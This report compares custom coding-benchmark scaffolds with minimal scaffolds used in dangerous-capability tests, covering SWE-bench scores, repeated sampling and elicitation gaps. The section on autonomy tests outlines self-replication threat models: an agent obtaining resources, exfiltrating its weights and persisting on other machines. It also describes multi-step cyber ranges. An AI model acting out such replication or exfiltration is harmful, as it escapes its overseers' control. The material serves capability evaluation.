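# Custom agent scaffolds in coding benchmarks and minimal scaffolds in autonomy and cyber evaluations

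## What an agent scaffold does and which tests are being compared

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act on a computer. The model alone can only read and write text, so it cannot open a file, run a program or find out that the program crashed. The software, called a scaffold or harness, sends the model its instructions, runs the commands it writes, feeds the output back and ends the attempt. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses "agent" for the combination of model and scaffold. *Best Practice* (2026), a joint guide from nine countries and the European Union through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines an agent as a system that pursues a goal autonomously, uses tools and works in a loop, with a scaffold to manage the calls, the tools and the text given to the model.

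Developers test agents for two main purposes. One is to show what a new model can do, usually with a programming score published at launch. The other is to find out whether the model could do something seriously harmful, such as break into a network or copy itself to other machines. If developers use a carefully fitted scaffold for the first kind of test and a generic one for the second, the scores will reflect the same model at different strengths.

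### One loop, one bug

The usual minimal scaffold is a loop called ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", which Yao, Zhao and colleagues described formally in *ReAct* (2022). At step *t* the agent receives an observation oₜ and chooses an action aₜ using a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), where the context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) is everything it has seen and done so far. In a language-model agent, the model supplies the policy. The paper's contribution was to add the set L of all pieces of language to the set of possible actions A, so that Â = A ∪ L. An action from L is called a thought. It doesn't change the outside world or return an observation, but it is added to the context, so the model can use it at the next step. In the first experiments, on questions answerable from Wikipedia, the agent had only three outside actions: search for a page, look up a string on it, and finish with an answer.

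Anthropic published a log of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, fixing a small bug, which shows how the loop works. The scaffold first copies the bug report into a prompt that also suggests a way of working. The model has one tool to run shell commands and another to view and edit files. It replies with a little reasoning and a request to see how the repository (the project's collection of code) is laid out. The scaffold extracts the request from the reply, carries it out, appends the listing to the context and calls the model again. The model then writes a short script to reproduce the bug and asks to run it, and the output shows the reported error. It edits the source code, reruns the script and reads the new output. It submits the fix after twelve steps. The project's tests, which the model never saw, run on the altered code only after submission. In this case the code passed.

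The model only produced text in that exchange. The scaffold determined what came back after each command and what happened when a command made no sense. Anthropic's editing tool, for example, replaces a passage only if it occurs exactly once in the file, and otherwise returns an error message so that the model can try again. When the company's engineers saw models get file paths wrong after moving to another directory, they fixed the problem without changing the loop by making the tool require the full path every time.

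### The parts that engineers can change

At least seven parts of a scaffold can vary while the model stays fixed. The simplest is the prompt, which may be a single sentence of instruction or may include a recommended procedure, documentation for every tool and a worked demonstration.

Designers have more choices to make about tools. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, argued that the ordinary Linux shell suits a model badly because it has no simple command for changing a few lines of a file, gives no warning after an invalid edit, and can return screens of irrelevant search matches. Their scaffold shows 100 lines of a file at a time. If a search finds more than 50 results, the scaffold shows none of them and suggests a narrower query. A linter, a program that detects errors in code, checks every edit. The scaffold discards any edit that fails and shows the model what went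 wrong.

Context management determines what the model rereads at each step. The record grows with every command, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. SWE-agent keeps the latest five outputs in full and reduces each older one to a single line. This also stops the model from working with outdated views of a file it has since changed.

Some scaffolds add helper agents. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compares a plain ReAct loop with two more elaborate designs on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks. In one, the model writes a plan without access to tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt. In the other, the same model serves as a planner that splits up the task, an actor that does the pieces, and a rater that accepts the work or sends it back.

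A scaffold also handles retries, selection and stopping. It can reject a malformed command and prompt the model again, as SWE-agent does until it gets a valid one. It can also generate several candidate solutions and submit the one that looks best. Anthropic let its agent run until the model signalled that it was finished or had used up its context of 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Yang and colleagues set a limit of four dollars per task, at which point the scaffold submitted whatever edits existed, so an agent that reached the limit before finishing could still score.

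A minimal scaffold is a single loop with a short prompt and a few general tools that nobody has tuned to the task. A custom scaffold has prompts, tools or control flow that somebody has tuned for a benchmark, a domain or a model. The two differ in the work put into tuning them. A diagram of the scaffold does not show that work, and the scaffold's size is a poor guide to it. Anthropic called its own scaffold minimal, and it has only one prompt and two tools. But the company optimised it for a particular model, and its engineers put a lot of work into finding ways a model might misread the tool descriptions and rewriting them to prevent it. SWE-agent has special commands, but it also runs a ReAct loop.

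### Three families of test

The main coding test here is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues (bug reports and requests) from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened an older, larger benchmark for vague descriptions and unfair tests. The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the original human repair. Its solution is then checked with two groups of unit tests, which are small programs that each check one piece of behaviour. Tests in the first group failed before the human repair and passed after it. Tests in the second group passed both times, so they detect whether the agent has broken something that used to work. An issue counts as resolved only if both groups pass. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) points out that the material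 is narrow. It comes from twelve Python projects, one of which supplies nearly half the issues, and an experienced engineer could finish about nine in ten of the repairs within an hour. The projects are also public, so models have probably been trained on the code.

Autonomy tests measure whether an agent can complete long tasks without human help. Many of the tasks are ordinary software jobs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, uses them to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of human work that the model completes half the time. Other tasks concern self-replication. *Evaluating LMAs Realistic Tasks*, an early paper on METR's site, described the worrying case as an agent that can earn money, buy computing power, and install its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and scaffolding on new systems. *RepliBench* has 86 tasks in 20 families, grouped under four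 headings: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, replicating onto other computers, and persisting there. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs these tasks in a sealed environment and simulates payment processors and cloud providers where possible. In one family, the agent must set up working copies of itself across a network, and those copies must be able to do the same.

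Cyber tests are either capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs) or cyber ranges. In a CTF, the agent breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string, the flag. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent must complete a long chain of steps. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a range with nine flags, which together make up a multi-step attack. The institute grades the difficulty of its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need, from a technically minded novice to an expert with ten years in the field. A range probably requires better context management than a single CTF, because the agent may find a password on an early machine and not need it until much later.

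### Elicitation

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual methods: prompts that encourage planning, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, an agent scaffold, and groups of model instances that criticise one another. Nearly all of these are part of the scaffold. Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, can also raise a score but is not part of the scaffold.

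The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's recorded test score and the score it would have reached with better elicitation. Evaluators can't observe the second score directly, so they can only try to improve the elicitation and see whether the score rises. Any increase they find is a minimum estimate of the gap, because someone else might get a higher score.

In its guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024) called a failure spurious if a small fix would remove it on every task. For example, the scaffold might cut off the end of the instructions, or the agent might submit an answer unchecked with most of its token budget unused. A real failure has no obvious remedy, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea. Some failures fall in between because a change that helps on one task hurts on another. METR advised evaluators to fix spurious failures, even during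 the final test, and to leave the real ones once a genuine attempt at improvement had failed. Evaluators should then declare that they know of no easy way to raise performance dramatically. METR described all of this as informed guesswork and had not tested by experiment whether failures fall into these categories.

An evaluator who tunes a scaffold on the same tasks that supply the final score may fit it to those tasks alone, and the score then overstates what the model can do elsewhere. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends separate sets of items for tuning and for reporting. It also says that scoring should be the same for every model, but that how far prompts and settings should be the same depends on the purpose of the evaluation. An evaluator who wants to rank ten models may reasonably give them all the same generic scaffold,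 but this shows rather little about the most that any one of them could do.

### What is in dispute

OpenAI reported that on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-issue subset of the original benchmark, GPT-4 resolved 2.7% of the issues with one early scaffold and 28.3% with another, called CodeR. These results come from leaderboard entries, not a controlled experiment. The early scaffold also had no loop. It retrieved some files that looked relevant and had the model write the repair in one go. Much of the difference may therefore come from turning a model into an agent at all, so the comparison doesn't measure how much a custom scaffold outperforms a plain ReAct loop.

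Weak elicitation lowers the score in any test, but the harm depends on what people conclude from the score. A launch score supports a claim that the model can do something, and that claim still holds if a better scaffold would have raised the score. Dangerous-capability results often have to support the opposite claim, that the model cannot do something. UK AISI built its replication suite from component tasks partly so that models' failures could support such claims. For these claims, a poor scaffold gives false reassurance, because anyone who later misuses the model can use a different one. METR's guidelines mention both thieves who modify a stolen model and ordinary users who try many approaches until one works.

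The same tasks can serve as a coding benchmark or an autonomy evaluation, depending on how they are used. OpenAI prepared SWE-bench Verified to help track autonomy under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for monitoring catastrophic risks. Anthropic used the same 500 issues to present an upgraded model as the state of the art.

The comparison involves two separate claims. The first is that developers and evaluators work harder on scaffolds for launch scores than on scaffolds for dangerous-capability tests. This can be checked from documents if they disclose which scaffold was used, who tuned it and for how long. UK AISI acknowledges that it does not always run tailored scaffolding experiments and may underestimate what models can do, which is some reason to take this claim seriously. The second claim is that the difference in effort affects results, so that a better scaffold around the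 same model would noticeably raise its score on autonomy or cyber tasks. Testing this requires comparisons that hold the model and the tasks fixed.

Either claim could be true without the other. A developer might neglect the scaffold in its cyber tests and barely lower the model's score, because the model lacks the skill or already works well in a bare loop. Or a developer might spend equal effort on both kinds of test and still get scores far below what the model could achieve with a better scaffold.

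## How developers build scaffolds and retry loops for coding benchmarks

Anthropic described the agent behind its coding score for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in enough detail for other companies to copy most of it. With a prompt and two tools, the model resolved 49% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, up from the previous best of 45%. For later models, Anthropic kept this small agent and also reported a higher score, which it got by running the agent several times on each issue and submitting the most promising result. Unlike tuning an agent, which takes engineering time once, these repeated runs use extra computing on every task.

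### The tuning inside a small agent

Anthropic built its scaffold on SWE-agent's code and left as many decisions as possible to the model. The shell tool accepts a single input, the command to run, so most of the design work went into the tool's description. The engineers used it to tell the model how to escape special characters, how to run a command in the background, and that it had no internet access. Without that last warning, a model might waste several steps trying to download a package.

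The editing tool is more complex. The engineers tried several ways for a model to specify file edits and chose to have it replace an exact passage because that was the most reliable. They refined both tools on a wide variety of agentic tasks, and neither is specific to bug repair. An evaluator could probably use them in an autonomy or cyber test without repeating that work.

Anthropic set no limit on the number of steps. The bug fix described earlier took twelve, but many successful attempts ran to hundreds of turns and more than 100,000 tokens. Long attempts are expensive because the scaffold sends the whole history back to the model with every call. If each step adds *t* tokens, the model processes t + 2t + … + nt = t·n(n+1)/2 tokens over *n* steps. Twelve steps require 78t tokens and a hundred steps require 5,050t, which is about 65 times as many tokens for about eight times as many steps.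 Providers reduce the cost by charging less for text that the model has recently processed.

The agent couldn't view image files, which made issues in Matplotlib, a plotting library, especially hard to debug. Some correct repairs failed because of faults in the test environment. Anthropic expected outside developers to beat 49% quickly.

Some developers used equally small agents. Bloop's *Scoring 71% on SWE-bench Verified in half the steps* describes the vendor's agent for Claude 4 Sonnet, which worked best after the company removed its custom tools. Bloop kept two tools that, by its account, Anthropic had trained the model to use. If that is right, part of the tuning had moved from the scaffold into the model. A two-tool loop would then be less generic than it looks, and an evaluator who gave the same model unfamiliar tools might lose some of the benefit. Trae, another vendor, by contrast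 gave its Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent four tools, one of which builds a graph of the code. It announced a score of 71.0% in one sentence and 70.6% in the next.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two scores

Anthropic added a third tool for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. This "planning tool" gave the model a place to write down its reasoning between commands, much like a ReAct thought written as a tool call. It was separate from the model's built-in extended thinking, which Anthropic left off for the main coding score. Notebookcheck's *Anthropic launches smarter Claude 3.7 Sonnet AI that can play Pokémon Red* reprints the announcement and the methods appendix that describes this setup.

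Anthropic did not publish the planning tool. Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* (2025) describes how the company copied Anthropic's design and had to find its own replacement for the missing tool. Augment chose "sequential thinking", another Anthropic tool, which the model uses to record numbered thoughts. Augment prompted the model to use at least five thoughts and to consider five to seven possible causes of a bug before narrowing them down to one or two.

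Augment Code also reported that its score did not change when it modified the editing and shell tools, used the model's thinking mode, or searched the code more elaborately. A second agent that repaired broken tests fixed some solutions but broke others that had been correct, for no net gain. The company concluded that the score depended largely on the quality of the model and that work on prompts soon brought no further improvement. It gave no figures for the separate variants, so this is more an engineer's impression than a measurement, but the company's strong incentive to find a better scaffold makes the conclusion more credible.

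Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 63.7% of 489 issues in single attempts. Anthropic raised the score on the same issues to 70.3% by running several attempts in parallel on each issue and discarding every patch (set of edits) that broke the project's visible tests. A scoring model then ranked the remaining patches, and Anthropic submitted the top one. Anthropic did not use the hidden tests that decide the grade to choose a patch. The visible tests catch a patch that breaks something else but can miss one that leaves the bug in place, so the scoring model had to make the harder judgement of whether a patch fixed the bug.

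Anthropic did not disclose how many attempts it ran on each issue. On a science benchmark and a mathematics contest, it generated 256 responses to choose from, according to *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a launch-day summary. That number may not apply to coding, where a single attempt can take a hundred calls to the model, so nobody outside the company can work out how much computation the 70.3% score required.

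The appendix to *Introducing Claude 4* describes nearly the same procedure for Anthropic's next models. Anthropic dropped the planning tool, left extended thinking off again, and scored the models on all 500 issues.

| Model | Tools | Issues counted | Standard score | With sampling and selection | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | shell, editing, planning | 489 | 63.7% | 70.3% | 6.6 points |
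| Claude Opus 4 | shell, editing | 500 | 72.5% | 79.4% | 6.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | shell, editing | 500 | 72.7% | 80.2% | 7.5 points |

Extra attempts and a selector thus recovered between 18% and 27% of the issues that the standard run had failed, with the model unchanged.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that one attempt resolves a given issue with probability *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

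pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.4 and three attempts, this gives 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784.

The formula is correct for one issue but gives far too high a result if *p* is the average score on a whole benchmark. *Claude Sonnet 5*, a comparison of coding scores by the vendor Verdent, lists the company's own agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 76.1% for one attempt and 81.2% for three, on all 500 issues. For p = 0.761 and k = 3, the formula predicts 98.6%, but the two extra attempts solved only about a fifth of the issues that the first attempt failed.

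The main reason is that issues differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent attempts ten issues, of which it resolves four 90% of the time, two 40% of the time, and four never. With one attempt at each, it resolves an average of 4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.4 = 4.4 issues, a score of 44%. With three attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 99.9% on each easy issue and 78.4% on each middling one, so the expected score is 4 × 0.999 + 2 × 0.784 = 5.56 issues, or about 56%. Applying the formula to the average of 44% would have given 82%. Two thirds of the gain comes from the two middling issues, and no number of attempts would resolve the four impossible ones. Attempts are therefore correlated across the benchmark, because if the first attempt at an issue fails, the issue is probably a hard one and the second attempt is more likely to fail too.

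The 56% in this example is the coverage, the share of issues that at least one attempt solves. A benchmark accepts only one patch per issue, so the developer has to choose among the attempts. Choosing at random brings the score back to 44%. A selector that closes half the gap between random and perfect choice would score about 50%.

### Coverage and selection in CodeMonkeys

In *CodeMonkeys*, Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues (2025) designed a scaffold around repeated attempts and measured each of these quantities. Their main model was the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with which Anthropic had scored 49%.

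The system first selects files for the model's context. A smaller, cheaper model reads every Python file in the project outside the test directories and marks the ones that seem relevant. Claude then ranks these, and the scaffold adds the highest-ranked files to the context, up to 128,000 tokens. The scaffold runs this search once per issue and reuses the result across ten attempts. Repeating the search for each attempt would have made it the most expensive part of the system.

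Sharing the search also means that if it misses a needed file, all ten attempts start without it. This happened on 7.4% of the issues, according to the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, which released the system. On those issues, an attempt can succeed only if the model finds a different fix from the one the project's programmers made.

In each attempt, the model first writes a script that reproduces the bug. It then drafts an edit, runs the script on the code with and without that edit, and revises the script and the edit. The scaffold allows up to eight rounds for the script and eight for the edit. The model can keep correcting the script while it edits, because a faulty script that always reports an error would fail even a correct edit.

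To select an edit, the scaffold reuses the model's own scripts to test all ten and keeps the three that pass the most. Claude then writes more tests to tell the three apart, looks at the results and chooses one.

At least one of the ten edits was correct on 69.8% of the 500 issues. Choosing among them at random would have scored 45.8%. Voting with the scripts alone scored 53.0%, and asking the model to choose without any filtering scored 52.0%. The full procedure scored 57.4%, recovering 11.6 of the 24 points between random and perfect selection. On 62 issues (12.4%), the system produced a correct edit but submitted a wrong one.

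The whole run cost $2,291.90, or about $4.58 per issue, close to SWE-agent's $4 limit for a single attempt. Writing the edits accounted for 60% of the cost and selection for 6%. The system scored about eight points higher than Anthropic's two-tool agent, which used the same model.

Developers can also spend a budget on more rounds within each attempt. Ehrlich and colleagues varied both the number of attempts and the number of rounds, and found that after the first few rounds, settings with similar total cost had similar coverage. Final scores can still differ, because a larger pool of candidates may be harder to choose from, while a single long attempt needs no selector.

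Mixing systems helped more. When the team pooled its edits with those of four leading entries on the benchmark's leaderboard, coverage rose to 80.8% and the selector scored 66.2%, compared with 62.8% for the best single entry. Different systems probably fail on different issues more often than ten runs of one system do. Zencoder, a vendor, also mixed models. It ran four agents in parallel, each on either Claude 3.7 Sonnet or OpenAI's o4-mini, and used OpenAI's o3 to choose among the four patches. It reported a score of 70%.

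Coding agents that make several attempts at a task need a selector to choose which one to submit, because they can't see the hidden tests. In a capture-the-flag task, the flag shows which attempt worked, so coverage (the share of tasks solved by at least one attempt) is a better guide there to what a persistent attacker could do.

### Issues left out of the score

The 489 issues in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results were those that Anthropic's computers could grade. On the other eleven, even the official human fix failed the tests. Anthropic listed those eleven and counted them as failures in the single-attempt score it compared with the public leaderboard, which lowers that score from 63.7% to about 62.3%. It reported the 70.3% score, which used extra attempts, only for the 489 issues. On those issues the extra attempts added 6.6 points, but comparing 70.3% with 62.3% would make the gain look like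 eight.

OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the benchmark's 500 issues, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on how the research organisation Epoch AI runs the benchmark. Anthropic compared its Claude 4 results on all 500 issues with OpenAI scores on a 477-issue subset.

A model that scores 75% on 477 issues has resolved about 358 of them. Its score on the full set of 500 would be 71.6% if it failed all 23 omitted issues and 76.2% if it resolved them all. In practice, omitting issues seems to have a much smaller effect. Epoch AI, which leaves out 16 issues that don't run reliably on its computers, found that leaving them out of another group's results for GPT-5 Mini would change the score from 59.9% to 59.8%. Omissions are therefore a minor source of error next to repeated sampling, as long as the developer drops issues because they can't be graded and not because its model fails them.

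Small samples are a bigger problem. Verdent reports that its agent scored 82% on a random sample of 100 issues with the model's thinking mode on, and that the production version scored 76.1% on all 500. A score near 82% on 100 issues has a standard error of about four percentage points, so chance could account for much of the difference.

### Coding scores in the launches of 2026

Newer models don't fit the older settings. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, always thinks before it answers and has a default effort level of "high". Anthropic gave scores without extended thinking for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4, which is impossible for this model. Its context also holds a million tokens, so under the old rule of running until the context is full, an attempt could grow to five times the length allowed for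 Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", and Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 includes another coding benchmark, FrontierSWE v2, with scores of 69.9% for Fable 5.2 and 62.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. TecAdmin advises readers to treat such figures as the vendors' claims. The 7.6-point difference is about what sampling and selection alone added to Claude Sonnet 4's score on SWE-bench Verified, so it is evidence of a stronger model only if both models had the same number of attempts and comparable scaffolds and effort settings.

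Launch posts also report trials on single tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model, asked to cut loading times on every page of a web app, succeeded in 39 of 40 tries. Forty tries give a good estimate of *p* for that task but don't show how *p* varies between tasks, and the gain from repeated attempts depends on that variation. In its June 2026 launch post for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic referred readers to the system card for broader and more detailed results.

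Epoch AI publishes full settings for its runs. Its usual scaffold is a simple loop with a short prompt, a shell tool and two editing tools, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's. After every turn, the scaffold tells the model how much of its token budget is left. The limits are two million tokens of new text and twenty million of text the model has already processed, and Epoch has seen models reach them only in abnormal cases, such as getting stuck in a loop. The model has no network access, and Epoch deletes the later history of each project so that the model can't look up the human-written fix. Epoch also runs some models in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI offer to customers. In February 2026 it upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits at the same time and reran key models. Their scores rose significantly, so Epoch's results from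 before and after that date are not comparable.

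## How much the scaffold changes coding scores

Changing the scaffold but not the model shifts coding scores by 0 to 48 percentage points. The largest differences come from older models or from baseline scaffolds that suited the model badly. In 2026, two competent scaffolds often score less than ten points apart, and a plain loop sometimes beats the model developer's own coding product.

### The wide gaps of 2024

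GPT-4's rise from 2.7% to 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite compares an agent with a system that had no loop. Later comparisons used a working agent as the baseline and still found large gaps. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple scaffold and got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified, while the best public entry known to use that model had 62.2%. They pointed out that leading scaffolds usually let the model do more or use more computation on each task. Many are also tailored to the benchmark, with separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing test cases and retrying.

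Anthropic's two-tool agent scored 49% with the upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the two earlier results come from the same version, a little more than half of the 29-point gap between them came from better tools and prompts in a plain loop, with only one attempt per issue.

Other models of the period show similar gaps. Brand and Denain listed GPT-4o at 23% in SWE-agent and 33.2% in Agentless, another open-source scaffold. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools, but its developer reported 57.6% with Agentless. In Epoch's runs, some models often failed to call the tools correctly, which ended the attempt. Some of R1's 25-point gap may therefore come from what METR calls spurious failures, where the model could have written the repair but could not use the tools correctly.

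UK AISI tracked the gap between the strongest model of each period in a simple ReAct loop and the strongest agent built on an outside developer's scaffold. The gap was widest in late 2024, when scaffolding produced "an almost 40% increase in average success rate", according to the institute. That could mean 40 percentage points or a relative increase of 40%. If the best agent scored about 62%, the simple loop would have scored about 22% on the first reading and about 44% on the second. The second figure falls between the 33% that Pimpale and colleagues measured and Anthropic's 49%, so the relative reading seems more likely.

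For most of that series, a new model in a simple loop did not match the previous generation's best agent. The two lines began to converge in 2025. UK AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less useful, the benchmark was running out of unsolved tasks, or scaffold developers had not yet caught up with the newest models.

### A baseline that many models could not use

The 48-point difference comes from Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025). *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* tested 14 models on 50 randomly chosen issues from SWE-bench Verified, using SWE-agent and a generalist scaffold meant for many kinds of benchmark. In the generalist scaffold, the model takes every action by writing Python code. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its low effort setting, resolved 54% of the issues in SWE-agent and 6% in the generalist scaffold. Its SWE-agent run cost more in total ($259.20, compared with $87.03) but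 less per resolved issue ($9.60, compared with $29).

Another OpenAI model, o3, resolved none of the 50 issues in the generalist scaffold, at a cost of $585.71. A model that strong should manage at least some easy repairs, so a mismatch with the scaffold is a more likely explanation than a lack of ability.

GPT-5 is a useful check because several groups have tested it. On the 50 issues, it scored 46% in SWE-agent and 12% in the generalist scaffold. Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks on many developers' models, reported a score of 69% on all 500 issues in a loop whose only tool was a shell. With a sample of 50, the first two scores each have a standard error of five to seven points, which is too small to explain the differences. Effort settings and limits may also have differed between the groups. But the simplest of the three scaffolds got the highest score, so the generalist scaffold's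 results are weak evidence of what a good minimal loop can do.

This matters for a reanalysis of the whole leaderboard by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who used the generalist scaffold as their baseline throughout. They measured accuracy in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a one-point gain is a bigger improvement near the top of the scale. Going from 94% to 95% adds 0.19, compared with 0.04 for going from 50% to 51%. On CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research, some specialist scaffolds matched the generalist's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so switching to one of these scaffolds cut costs by as much as roughly two years of progress in models.

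Gundlach and colleagues also found that the scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the model did, after allowing for price and benchmark. But most of the specialist scaffolds ran on only one benchmark each, so the regression mostly measures how far each one beat the same generalist scaffold. A weaker or stronger baseline would have changed the result. They make the same point about their results in general, and add that the specialist scaffolds may fit their own benchmarks too closely to work elsewhere.

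Their finding that the effect depends on the model is less vulnerable to this problem. On GAIA, switching from the generalist to a specialist research scaffold improved some models and made others worse. On ScienceAgentBench, a scaffold that has the model debug its own code made all models cheaper to run and more accurate. Changing the scaffold reordered the models on most benchmarks, although the order changed little on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. Ndzomga (2026), whom Starace cites, found more stable rankings. Across 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, scaffold changes made absolute scores hard to predict but left the rank order of the models intact.

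### Comparisons under matched conditions

Leaderboard entries differ in too many ways to show which part of a scaffold matters, so Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, ran a small experiment with three models in three scaffolds. They ran each combination twice on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 50 steps. The minimal scaffold did not compress its context, retry failed tool calls or check the model's work. The improved one compressed the context, shortened the tool descriptions and retried after failures. The full one also ran a check at every step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

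| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Range across scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 13.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 8.5 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 8.5 points |
| Range across models | 3.0 points | 2.5 points | 5.0 points | |

The average variance across scaffolds was 7.8 times the average variance across models. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that this ratio holds in general, and their design favoured a high ratio because they chose three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and three scaffolds that differed in the features they expected to matter. The order of the models also changed in six of nine comparisons, but two of those changes depend on Kimi K2.6's half-point lead over GPT-5.4 in the improved scaffold, a difference of one success in 200 attempts.

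All three models scored between 76% and 78% on the full benchmark in Vals AI's shell-only loop, well above their scores in Zhang and colleagues' full scaffold. The 100 issues may have been harder than average, and the 50-step limit may have cut off attempts that would have succeeded. Even so, the experiment seems to show how much repairs improve a weak scaffold, and an evaluator with a good minimal loop should expect a smaller gain.

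*Why benchmarking is hard*, a newsletter post by Epoch AI, reported differences of similar size. Switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed the result by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Zhang and colleagues read these figures as percentage points. In Epoch's experience, scaffolds matter most for weaker models. The post also describes other causes of score differences that a careless comparison could mistake for a scaffold effect. OpenAI gained up to 3% on the same benchmark by using its newer programming interface instead of the older standard one. Some companies that host open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, return cut-off or empty answers, so scores from two different hosts could differ for reasons unrelated to the scaffold.

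Finished scaffolds seem to differ less from one another in accuracy. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source coding agents on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a benchmark of command-line tasks. With the model fixed, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference had a confidence interval that excluded zero. The number of tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times. Each agent also failed in its own way with both models. Goose mostly made reasoning errors, OpenCode tended to idle until time ran out, and OpenHands-SDK failed at verification or reached its turn limit. Fifty tasks are too few to rule out a moderate difference in accuracy, but the difference in token use is too large to be due to chance in the sample.

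Starace's GAIA study tested scaffolds outside coding. He registered his hypotheses before running it, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering comparison afterwards. He ran five models in a plain ReAct loop and in the two structured scaffolds described earlier, which both include a planning step. The largest gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder of two levels. GPT-5.5's gaps were 4 points on the easier level and 6 on the harder one.

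The 28-point gap for Opus depends on how failed runs are treated. Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. A software fault caused most of the failures, mainly affecting the Claude models in the two structured scaffolds. Opus's gap was 14 points when Starace counted failed runs as wrong answers and 28 when he left out the runs with the fault. Leaving them out is reasonable if the fault struck at random, but it inflates the gap if longer runs on harder questions were more likely to fail. A third analysis, limited to questions for which every combination had at least one completed attempt, gave a result close to the first.

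The ReAct loop had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so a structured scaffold's lead over ReAct may come partly from the tools. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money. A model that can plan in its own reasoning might gain less from a separate planning step.

Opus gained the most of the three Claude models at the harder level when the faulty runs are excluded, contrary to Starace's expectation that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. This weakens the case for a general rule that the gap closes as models improve, though the tool difference also affects the result.

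### Why a bare shell now resolves 97% of the issues

By September 2026 the top scores in the SWE-bench Verified table came from one of the simplest scaffolds in use, mini-SWE-agent. Vals AI lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% with this scaffold, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model a prompt describing the task and a single tool, the Linux shell, so the model has to search and edit files with ordinary commands. Vals AI chose it to make scores depend as much as possible on the model, but concedes that any given model might do better with a different scaffold. SWE-bench's own shell-only leaderboard takes the same approach. The software blogger Willison noted in February 2026 that using one prompt for every model is fair but does not measure the quality of the different scaffolds.

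With this scaffold fixed, each generation of models scored higher than the last. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.4%, Opus 4.6 78.2%, Opus 4.7 82.0%, Opus 4.8 88.6% and Opus 5 97.0%. These gains therefore came from changes in the models, whether in skill or in familiarity with the benchmark.

One reason is that a shell inside a code project already gives the model most of what it needs. The model can run the program, read the error, write a test and try again. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, points out that builds, tests and logs give coding agents mechanical feedback that most other fields lack. The CodeMonkeys scaffold had to lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet through writing a reproduction script and revising the fix, but a newer model can decide to do this itself. UK AISI also observes that reasoning models can keep track of context and break down problems,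 which planning scaffolds used to handle. Even with this simple loop, Opus 5 used about 1.1 million tokens per issue, at a cost of $1.29.

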